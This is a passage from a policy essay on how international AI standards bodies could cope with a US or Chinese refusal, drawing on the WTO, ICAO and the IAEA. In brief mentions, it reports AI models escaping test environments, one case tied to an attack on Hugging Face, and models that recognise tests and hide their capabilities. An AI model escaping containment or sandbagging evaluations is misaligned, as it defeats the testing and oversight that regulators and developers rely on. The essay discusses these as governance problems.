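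This is a serious threat, since a regulator may hesitate to restrict a model that European firms depend on. But each interruption also hurts the United States, because it gives those firms another reason to run Chinese models on their own machines, where neither the US government nor the developer can switch them off.

### Models that never reach the market

Market rules work poorly for a model that a company uses only internally. The company could use the model to write software, run experiments or build the next model, and sell only the results. The Hugging Face attack came from models in testing, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt over whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment.

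Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If courts accept that reading, the Commission can act after an escape, but it still could not require a safeguard for every model in testing. The rules would also never cover a company that used a dangerous model in secret and kept it from escaping.

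Rules that apply where a model is developed work better than rules that apply where it is sold. The Californian law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories with continuing access to training. These evaluators could observe development that a sales regulator cannot see. But a company can volunteer access only to its own training.

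### The objection that nobody can verify compliance

David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, rejects an agreement to slow development because the United States could not check whether China kept it. He argued that inspectors could verify nuclear commitments in the Cold War. With AI, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", he said on Fox News, according to the Associated Press. He concluded that slowing development would let China win the contest.

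Chinese commentators have the opposite worry, and neither side wants to act first without proof about the other. An account linked to Chinese state media wrote that talks could become substantive only after the United States showed that its safety rules worked equally well on its own companies.

The strength of Sacks's objection depends on what inspectors have to count. Most proposed agreements limit the computing power used in training, because chips are physical and come from few suppliers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, which allows a simple estimate of how much equipment someone would have to hide.

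| Operations used in training | H100 chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1 |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 |

A site with 100,000 of these chips uses well over 100 megawatts, and satellites or power records would probably reveal it, but a thousand chips fit in an ordinary commercial building. Sacks is therefore right about low limits but too pessimistic about high ones. Finding a data centre does not show what its owner is running there, so inspectors would also need records from the chips or access to the site.

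High limits on computing become less useful as training methods improve. Ball puts the yearly gain in efficiency at around 400%. Even if the computing needed for a given ability fell only fourfold a year, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would need about 6,000 two years later. An agreement would have to keep lowering its limit, and each reduction would make cheating easier to hide.

### Test methods

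A shared test method is the standard most likely to work without the United States or China. Institutes can run it on open Chinese models, and the EU can demand access to closed American models on its market. It is also a coordination standard, which suits developers that sell in several countries.

The testing method would also have to be good, and the science of testing is young. Small changes to the wording of a question can change a model's score. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has said tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that if a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, that is a fairly good sign of safety, while passing does not prove danger. But according to the Chinese framework, a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, so even a failure may not indicate safety.

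If the United States and China both rejected a shared method for testing AI models, European and Asian institutes could still publish comparable results for buyers and insurers to use. The institutes would know less about unreleased models, and rival tests might appear. But a developer would find it hard to ignore a bad result for a widely used model, whatever its government thought of the method.

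### Incident reporting

A common form for incident reports could also spread without either government's support. American developers already have to report incidents to Brussels and California, and will soon have to do so to New York, so one form would save them work. Even incomplete reports would help other companies find the same weaknesses in their own systems.

Getting companies to report everything is harder. The Commission's experience in 2026 shows that a legal duty and a large possible fine do not guarantee a full account of what went wrong, partly because the developers do not have one themselves. Foreign regulators have even less chance of learning about a failure inside a Chinese laboratory that harmed nobody abroad. A reporting system without the US and Chinese governments would therefore still provide useful warnings, but its statistics would be unreliable, because a year with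 few reports from one country might mean either that its models were safe or that its companies had not reported their failures.

### Limits on development

A limit on how developers train their most capable models is unlikely to work if either the United States or China rejects it. The EU can keep a model off its market, but it cannot stop a company from training that model in Texas or Shenzhen.

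An American refusal would probably do more damage than a Chinese one. If China refused and the United States agreed, American chip controls could at least slow Chinese developers and reduce what they gained by refusing. Amodei's plan to slow development relies on such controls, pairing restraint with keeping chips from China. China has no comparable leverage over American companies. But the controls also make a Chinese refusal more likely, because they give Beijing a reason to see any limit as an attempt to keep it behind. Its foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering within days of his proposal.

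## Rules that help a body survive a rejection

The founders of a standards body for frontier AI could not make the United States or China obey it, but they could limit the damage from a refusal. They could do this through rules on who fills its posts, who pays for it, whether a government can opt out of a single standard, what special rights the strongest members have, and which questions the body may answer. Older organisations have tried all five kinds of rule, and each had a drawback.

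### Appointments that no single member can block

A government that can keep a body's posts empty can stop the body's work, even when everyone else supports it. The WTO is an unusually good comparison because it appoints two groups of adjudicators under different rules. Appointing Appellate Body judges requires consensus. The two sides in a dispute try to agree on the panelists who hear the case first, and if they can't, the director-general can choose them. Posner and Yoo (2005) observe in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* that this rule makes it hard for a government to delay a panel.

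The United States left the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body without members by blocking appointments, but dispute panels kept forming, including some that ruled against it. Both serve the same governments and interpret the same treaties, so their different appointment rules are probably the main reason only the panels kept working. The comparison isn't perfect, because American officials resented the Appellate Body more than the panels.

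The statute of the International Court of Justice also protects the court by keeping judges in office until their successors take over. If the Appellate Body had had this rule, blocking new judges would have left the United States with the old ones, whose rulings it disliked. But a government that likes the sitting judges could keep them there indefinitely by blocking their successors.

Majority voting has a different drawback, because a major power's candidate can lose. In 2017 the International Court of Justice was left without a British judge for the first time, and Russia's candidate lost in 2023. Both countries have continued to appear before the court, but a government that loses such a vote has one more reason to call later rulings unfair. Filling posts also doesn't secure cooperation. Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI were appointed by a vote of 117 to two, but the vote didn't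 entitle them to an American developer's internal information.

### Funding that can absorb an exit

If a member that pays a share *s* of the budget leaves, the others must raise their payments by a fraction of *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) to keep the budget unchanged. If the departing member paid $22 of every $100, the others must pay $100 instead of $78, or about 28% more.

| Share of the budget that leaves | Rise in everyone else's payments |
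|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 22% | 28% |
| 42% | 72% |

The UN charges no member more than 22% of its regular budget, which is the United States' share. China's share is about 20%. An AI body that divided its budget the same way would get about two-fifths of its money from the two governments whose refusal would hurt it most. The last row shows what would happen if both left. In 1985 Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, suggested a ceiling of about 10%, but members never adopted it.

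UNESCO shows how much a lower share can help. In 2011 the United States, which owed 22% of the regular budget, stopped paying because members had admitted Palestine, and UNESCO had to cut programmes and staff. When the United States announced its latest exit in July 2025, director-general Audrey Azoulay put its share at 8%, but of a wider total that includes voluntary contributions, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. UNESCO had also had 14 years to find other donors, time a new body would not have.

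A standards body can also avoid depending on one government by selling its standards, as ISO and the IEC do. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out that this puts most of their standards behind a paywall. That would be a serious drawback for a safety test, because outside researchers would have to buy the method before they could look for flaws in it.

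Spreading the cost also removes a means of control that some governments want. *Why States Create International Tribunals* (Helfer and Slaughter, 2005) lists funding among the ways governments restrain independent courts. Security Council members created a war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia to satisfy public opinion, then at first denied it the money to prosecute anyone. A government that could never withhold money like this might refuse to create the court at all.

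### Formal ways to opt out

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has a four-step procedure that lets a government reject one standard without attacking the organisation.

1. The ICAO Council, a smaller group of elected states, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote.
2. Every member state has a period in which to disapprove. The standard fails only if a majority of them do.
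3. Under Article 38 of ICAO's founding convention, a state that finds the standard impracticable, or thinks different rules necessary, must notify ICAO of how its own rules differ.
4. ICAO tells the other states.

ICAO sets separate deadlines for disapproving a new rule and for filing differences from it. *Adoption of Amendment 41 to Annex 6, Part II* (ICAO, 2024), a letter to governments about new rules for private aeroplanes, gave them until 22 July to disapprove and until 28 October to file differences. *Implementation of Annex 9* (Thaker, 2018), a presentation for government officials, describes ICAO standards as having a "conditional binding force".

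A difference can cover a single clause, so a government doesn't have to oppose a whole amendment to avoid one requirement. For example, one ICAO amendment required private pilots to have a specific approval before using electronic flight bags, the devices that replace paper charts and manuals in the cockpit. European law had no such requirement, so EU governments had to notify ICAO of a difference.

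An opt-out can also produce a stronger text. In a body that works by consensus, an objector can insist on weakening a standard for everyone. If it can file a difference instead, it weakens the standard only for itself, and the others can keep the stricter version.

The United States publishes a long list of its differences from ICAO standards and remains an active member. This is only modest evidence that the opt-out helps keep members in, because American airlines need to land abroad, so the government would have strong reasons to stay anyway. The convention also attaches consequences to some differences. An aircraft that falls short of an international airworthiness standard must have this noted on its certificate, and it needs permission from each foreign country it enters.

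The system depends on governments filing honestly and completely, which has been a problem. According to a working paper for the ICAO Assembly, the official instructions did not explain in practical terms how to report differences. In March 2011 the ICAO Council had decided to invite governments to file differences electronically. An ICAO presentation (2025) shows that the organisation was still teaching officials about the electronic system's benefits and challenges at a workshop in Malaysia. If a country files nothing, others cannot tell whether it complies or has simply not checked.

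Opt-outs work better for standards that coordinate behavior than for standards that restrain it. A pilot can adjust to a country that measures air pressure in different units, as long as the country announces it. But a developer gains by skipping a costly safety test, and announcing the omission doesn't protect anyone else. An AI standards body could make each opt-out expire after two years, so the objector would have to defend it again in public, but this would only make refusal more embarrassing, not prevent it.

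### Special rights for the strongest members

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives the leading nuclear countries reliable seats on its board but no veto. The board has 35 seats for 182 member states, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa*, a report on the September 2026 board election. Under the IAEA statute, the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from each of the statute's eight regions not represented among those ten. Designated members currently hold 13 seats, and the whole membership elects the other 22.

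The board can designate the same country every year, while most elected members must step down after a two-year term. Each country on the board has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions, although the budget needs two-thirds. The strongest members are therefore nearly always on the board, but they can be outvoted.

Russia and China, both on the board according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих*, have lost such votes. In June 2024 they voted against a resolution demanding that Iran explain uranium traces at two undeclared sites. It passed by 20 votes to two, with 12 abstentions, and both countries stayed. The resolution did not settle the dispute with Iran, and another draft resolution went to the board in June 2026.

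Giving a major power a reliable seat does not stop it from walking out. In 1982 the IAEA's members refused to accept the credentials of Israel's delegation, and the United States suspended its participation. It returned the next year, after the agency confirmed that Israel could take part fully. Not having to win an election may have made returning easier, but the assurance about Israel was probably the main reason the United States came back.

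Other countries resented the special seats from the start. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes how 12 governments negotiated the statute in Washington in 1956. The first draft proposed a board of 16, with ten designated seats and six elected ones. Burma feared a monopoly, and India's delegate warned of a "colonial situation as bad or worse than any" so far. Egypt argued that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. The group eventually agreed on 23 seats.

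These arrangements are also hard to change. China's designated seat required an amendment, which members adopted in 1984 but which took effect only in 1990, according to Mayhew. A 1999 amendment to enlarge the board had still not taken effect in 2026 because too few members had ratified it. An AI body would face the problem sooner, since the ranking of countries in AI could change within a few years. A rule that reserves seats for "the most advanced" members would stay up to date longer than a list of countries, but members would have to agree on how to measure who is ahead.

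### A mandate limited to technical questions

A narrow technical mandate gives governments less to object to. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* considers ISO and the IEC more promising than the ITU for AI standards, partly for this reason. It cites criticism that the ITU's procedures were too weak to keep out poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some large American companies stopped taking part. Technical organisations also had a good survival record in the First World War, which suggests that a narrow mandate helps.

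Codex is a reason not to expect too much from separating the science from the politics, because governments there still fought over drug limits. The separation probably protected the scientists more than the standards. The EU rejected the ractopamine limit but still supported more money for the scientific panels.

For frontier AI, the main drawback is that a technical committee could not say how much risk is acceptable. It could establish that a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and how much that figure would vary if another laboratory repeated the test. But deciding whether a developer should be allowed to use such a model means weighing danger, profit and security. If the body left that decision to governments, countries could keep using its tests even if they disagreed about how much risk to accept, but one country might ban a model that another allows to be sold.

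A technical body may also have no way to raise an urgent problem itself. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* points out that ISO and the IEC do not set their own agenda and depend on proposals from their members. If no national body proposed a test for a newly discovered danger, the committee would not write one.

Someone also has to decide when a body has exceeded its written limits. WTO law prohibited the Appellate Body from adding to members' obligations, but the United States concluded that it had done so anyway. Legal scholars disagree about how much power individual governments should have to make that judgment.

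### Whether tribunals should depend on governments

Posner and Yoo argue that international tribunals work better when they depend on the governments that use them. In a dependent tribunal, the two sides choose judges for a single dispute, as in traditional arbitration. An independent tribunal has permanent judges with fixed terms and can hear a case without the defendant's consent to that case.

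They argue that governments go to court because they need someone neutral to assess the facts and the law, as when two countries would both rather have a border ruling than a war. In their view, an arbitrator who wants to be hired again has a reason to keep to what both sides agreed. A judge with a fixed term is freer to follow moral ideals or favour countries outside the dispute, and governments may then ignore the ruling or stop bringing cases.

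They tested this by comparing the GATT system, which let a losing government veto a ruling, with the more independent WTO system.

| Measure | GATT | WTO |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints a year | 9.2 (1948–1994) | 34.7 (1995–2003) |
| Complaints a year for each pair of members | 0.0039 (1989–1994) | 0.0042 (1995–2003) |
| Losing defendants that fully complied | 54% (1980–1994) | 73% (1995–2000) |
| Disputes that ended in full concessions | 38% (1980–1994) | 66% (1995–2000) |

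The WTO does better on every measure, but Posner and Yoo think most of the advantage disappears on closer inspection. The number of complaints per pair of members is almost the same, and the difference in compliance is not statistically significant. The WTO also covered new subjects, such as services and patents, where governments may have brought the easiest cases first. They admit compliance rates are hard to interpret, because a better court might settle easy disputes early and be left with the hardest ones.

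Helfer and Slaughter reply that Posner and Yoo are attacking a claim few people make. In an earlier article, Helfer and Slaughter had listed independence as just one of 13 factors that helped European courts succeed. They also object that the sample leaves out many courts that individuals can use directly, and they point out that the three tribunals with the highest combined scores for independence and effectiveness were the two main European courts and the Appellate Body. Posner and Yoo had treated the European courts as a special case because Europe was unusually united.

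Under the theory of "constrained independence", governments create independent courts because their promises are more believable when someone else judges whether they have kept them. They then limit the judges through precise treaty language, appointments, budgets and the power to reinterpret the rules. Powerful WTO members, for example, influenced the choice of Appellate Body judges and in some cases could effectively veto a candidate.

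Later events undermined that example. The United States had this influence for years but still came to believe that the judges were out of control, and it used its veto to close the tribunal. Helfer and Slaughter also quoted the legal scholar Richard Steinberg's warning that a court could not politically sustain rulings that kept going against a powerful member. Steinberg had found little sign of the problem in the WTO's first eight years, but his warning proved correct.

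The Appellate Body's fate supports Posner and Yoo, who gave it five out of five for independence, the highest score of any tribunal they rated. But since December 2019, a losing government has again been able to stop a ruling from taking effect, much as under GATT. If dependence made a system more useful, governments should have kept using this one, yet they have filed only about eight disputes a year. With 166 members, that is roughly 0.0006 disputes a year per pair, about a seventh of the earlier WTO rate. This is only weak evidence against Posner and Yoo, because the two counts use different methods and the pandemic and new tariffs also affect the comparison.

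The substitute appeal system is better evidence, because governments designed it after watching the Appellate Body fail. They chose to draw arbitrators at random from a standing pool of ten instead of letting the two sides pick them for each appeal, so the arbitrators are fairly independent of the parties. But the system binds only the governments that agreed to take part.

This suggests separating the judges' independence from the defendant's consent to be judged, which the five-point scale adds together. Posner and Yoo report full compliance in 40% of cases under the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, against 72% in its other cases, which governments usually brought by special agreement or under a particular treaty. The same judges decided both kinds, so their independence cannot explain the gap. Consent might explain it, although governments may agree to go to court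 mainly over disputes they are ready to settle.

The later record therefore favours independent judges with willing parties, which is closer to Helfer and Slaughter's position than to Posner and Yoo's. But it also shows that giving governments the power to correct a ruling is much safer than giving them the power to close the court. In 2001, for example, the United States, Canada and Mexico jointly clarified a clause in their trade agreement after an arbitration panel had read it broadly, and a later panel considered itself bound by the clarification.

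Gu (2025) proposes in *Remodel the World Trade Organization* that WTO members elect a board of about 20 that could interpret the treaties, much as the World Bank delegates decisions to 25 directors. Gu thinks the board could still work by consensus, since a small group reaches agreement more easily than the whole membership. But all 166 members would first have to agree to create the board.

### An invented case: testing before internal use

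Suppose an international body proposes a rule requiring an outside evaluator to test any model above a capability threshold before its developer uses it internally. The threshold is the ability to complete, without help, most software research tasks that take an expert a week. Testing takes six weeks. The United States rejects the rule in the first year because it does not want foreigners to decide when American companies may use their own software. China accepts it at first but rejects it in the second year, because it does not want its developers to wait while American ones go ahead. Every other large economy supports the rule.

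All of this is invented, but many details of the three designs come from published proposals. The rule is mostly a restraint standard, because testing delays the developer that does it.

| | Universal body deciding by consensus | Network of national institutes | Coalition controlling market access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the standard adopted? | No | Yes, as a voluntary method | Yes, in members' own laws |
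| Who follows it? | Countries that copy the draft | Developers that agree to early tests | Developers that need the coalition's customers |
| Can the objector stop the next one? | Yes | No, but it can withhold experts and access | Not by voting, but perhaps by retaliating |
| How can it return? | By dropping its objection | By sending its experts back | By meeting the standard, or having its own tests recognised |

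### The universal body

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written largely by Chinese researchers with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge, argues for a system centred on the United Nations. It calls for broad consensus as well as authority and efficiency. These aims conflict in this case because the United States' formal objection prevents the draft from becoming a standard, although other countries can copy it into their own laws.

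China's refusal in the second year has no effect because the proposal has already failed. In practice, China might never need to refuse. It could keep supporting the rule without consequence for as long as the United States blocked it, and nobody would learn whether Chinese developers would have accepted the tests.

If members adopt the rule before either government turns against it, it would formally stay in force, because repealing it would also need consensus. But either government could block every update, and the threshold would soon be out of date as models improved. An objector could easily return, since it would still have its seat and would only have to stop objecting, but it could demand concessions first.

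The founders could avoid the block by borrowing rules from older bodies. A board like the IAEA's could adopt the standard by majority while guaranteeing both powers a seat, and a procedure like ICAO's would let each opt out by filing a difference. The standard would still take effect for everyone else, and an objector could return by withdrawing its filing. Until then, American and Chinese developers could still skip the test. Both governments would also have to accept in advance that others could outvote them. The United States accepted this for the IAEA in the 1950s, when it was a leader in the technology and had helped write the first draft of the agency's statute.

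### The network of institutes

A network of institutes cannot require anything, so the proposal becomes a recommended test and threshold that each government may put into its own law. The American institute withdraws in the first year, and the others publish the method without it. Those institutes lose some of the people who know the leading developers best, so the next version may be worse.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* rates a like-minded group of this kind high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and gives safety thresholds as an example of what the group could write. The paper assumes that the United States would belong. Without American experts, the group would score lower on expertise and no higher on legitimacy.

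Some American companies might still let an institute in London or Tokyo test a model before release, perhaps because large customers ask for the results. These would mostly be companies that already test carefully. The institutes could not test the other companies' models before release, because that requires the developer's consent.

China was never in the network, so the institutes lose no staff when it refuses. They can still test Chinese models that anyone can download, but only after publication, which is too late for a rule about internal use. The refusal has a more serious effect on the American companies that had volunteered, because they have a stronger reason to stop waiting six weeks for a test once their Chinese competitors stop.

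Neither government could veto the network's next method, though each could tell its companies not to share models with foreign institutes. A government that objected could return more easily than in the other two designs, because it would have no treaty to ratify and no public vote to reverse. Its officials could rejoin a working group or adopt the same test under another name. China could also start with a less sensitive subject, such as plans for responding to incidents, which *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* suggests for a group that includes both powers.

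### The market coalition

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a stronger arrangement. As in the plan by Trager and colleagues, an international agency would certify countries, and only certified ones could import the most advanced chips. National regulators might eventually have to approve large training runs in advance, and independent evaluators would test models during training, before developers used them internally.

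Control over the chip supply could give such a coalition real power. Belfield notes that for many steps in making AI chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, while each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. But the proposal builds on American export controls, so when the United States refuses in the first year, the coalition loses most of its control over chips and has to rely on access to its customers instead.

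The coalition's members still adopt the rule in their own laws. Suppose an American developer earns $3 billion a year in profit from customers in the coalition, and waiting for tests costs it $2 billion a year. The developer would comply even though its own government has rejected the rule. Research on the WTO makes this plausible. Posner and Yoo cite a study by the economist Chad Bown, who found that winning a trade case was more likely to increase imports when the complainant was an important market for the defendant.

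China's refusal can reverse that decision. If Chinese competitors stop testing and win customers elsewhere, the delay might now cost the American developer $4 billion a year. The developer would then be better off leaving the coalition's market, even though it had kept complying after the first refusal. The coalition could respond by attracting more members or making the test faster. If the cost is proportional to the delay, a three-week test would bring it back to $2 billion and give the developer a reason to return.

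Checking compliance would be difficult even while developers stayed. A company could use a new model in secret and sell only an older one. Belfield mentions a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an unreported training run. The challenges would not reveal how a company used a finished model, and the coalition would need access to data centres in the country that had refused. At best, the coalition could require the records as a condition of sale.

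The World Internet Conference report criticises export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. An American refusal might make China less suspicious of the coalition, because it would no longer look like a tool of Washington. At the WTO, China did join the substitute appeal system that the United States stayed out of.

Neither objector has a vote on the coalition's next standard, but either could threaten tariffs or cut off supplies. The EU's retreat over airline emissions suggests that such threats can work. An objector would also find it harder to return than in a network, because it would have to change its domestic rules enough to pass certification. The coalition could make returning easier by accepting equivalent tests, as American regulators accept foreign companies' accounts prepared under international standards. An American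 auditor could then test a model by its own method, as long as it did so before internal use and looked for the same dangers. The members would do best to write that option into the first agreement, because offering it after a refusal would look like giving in.
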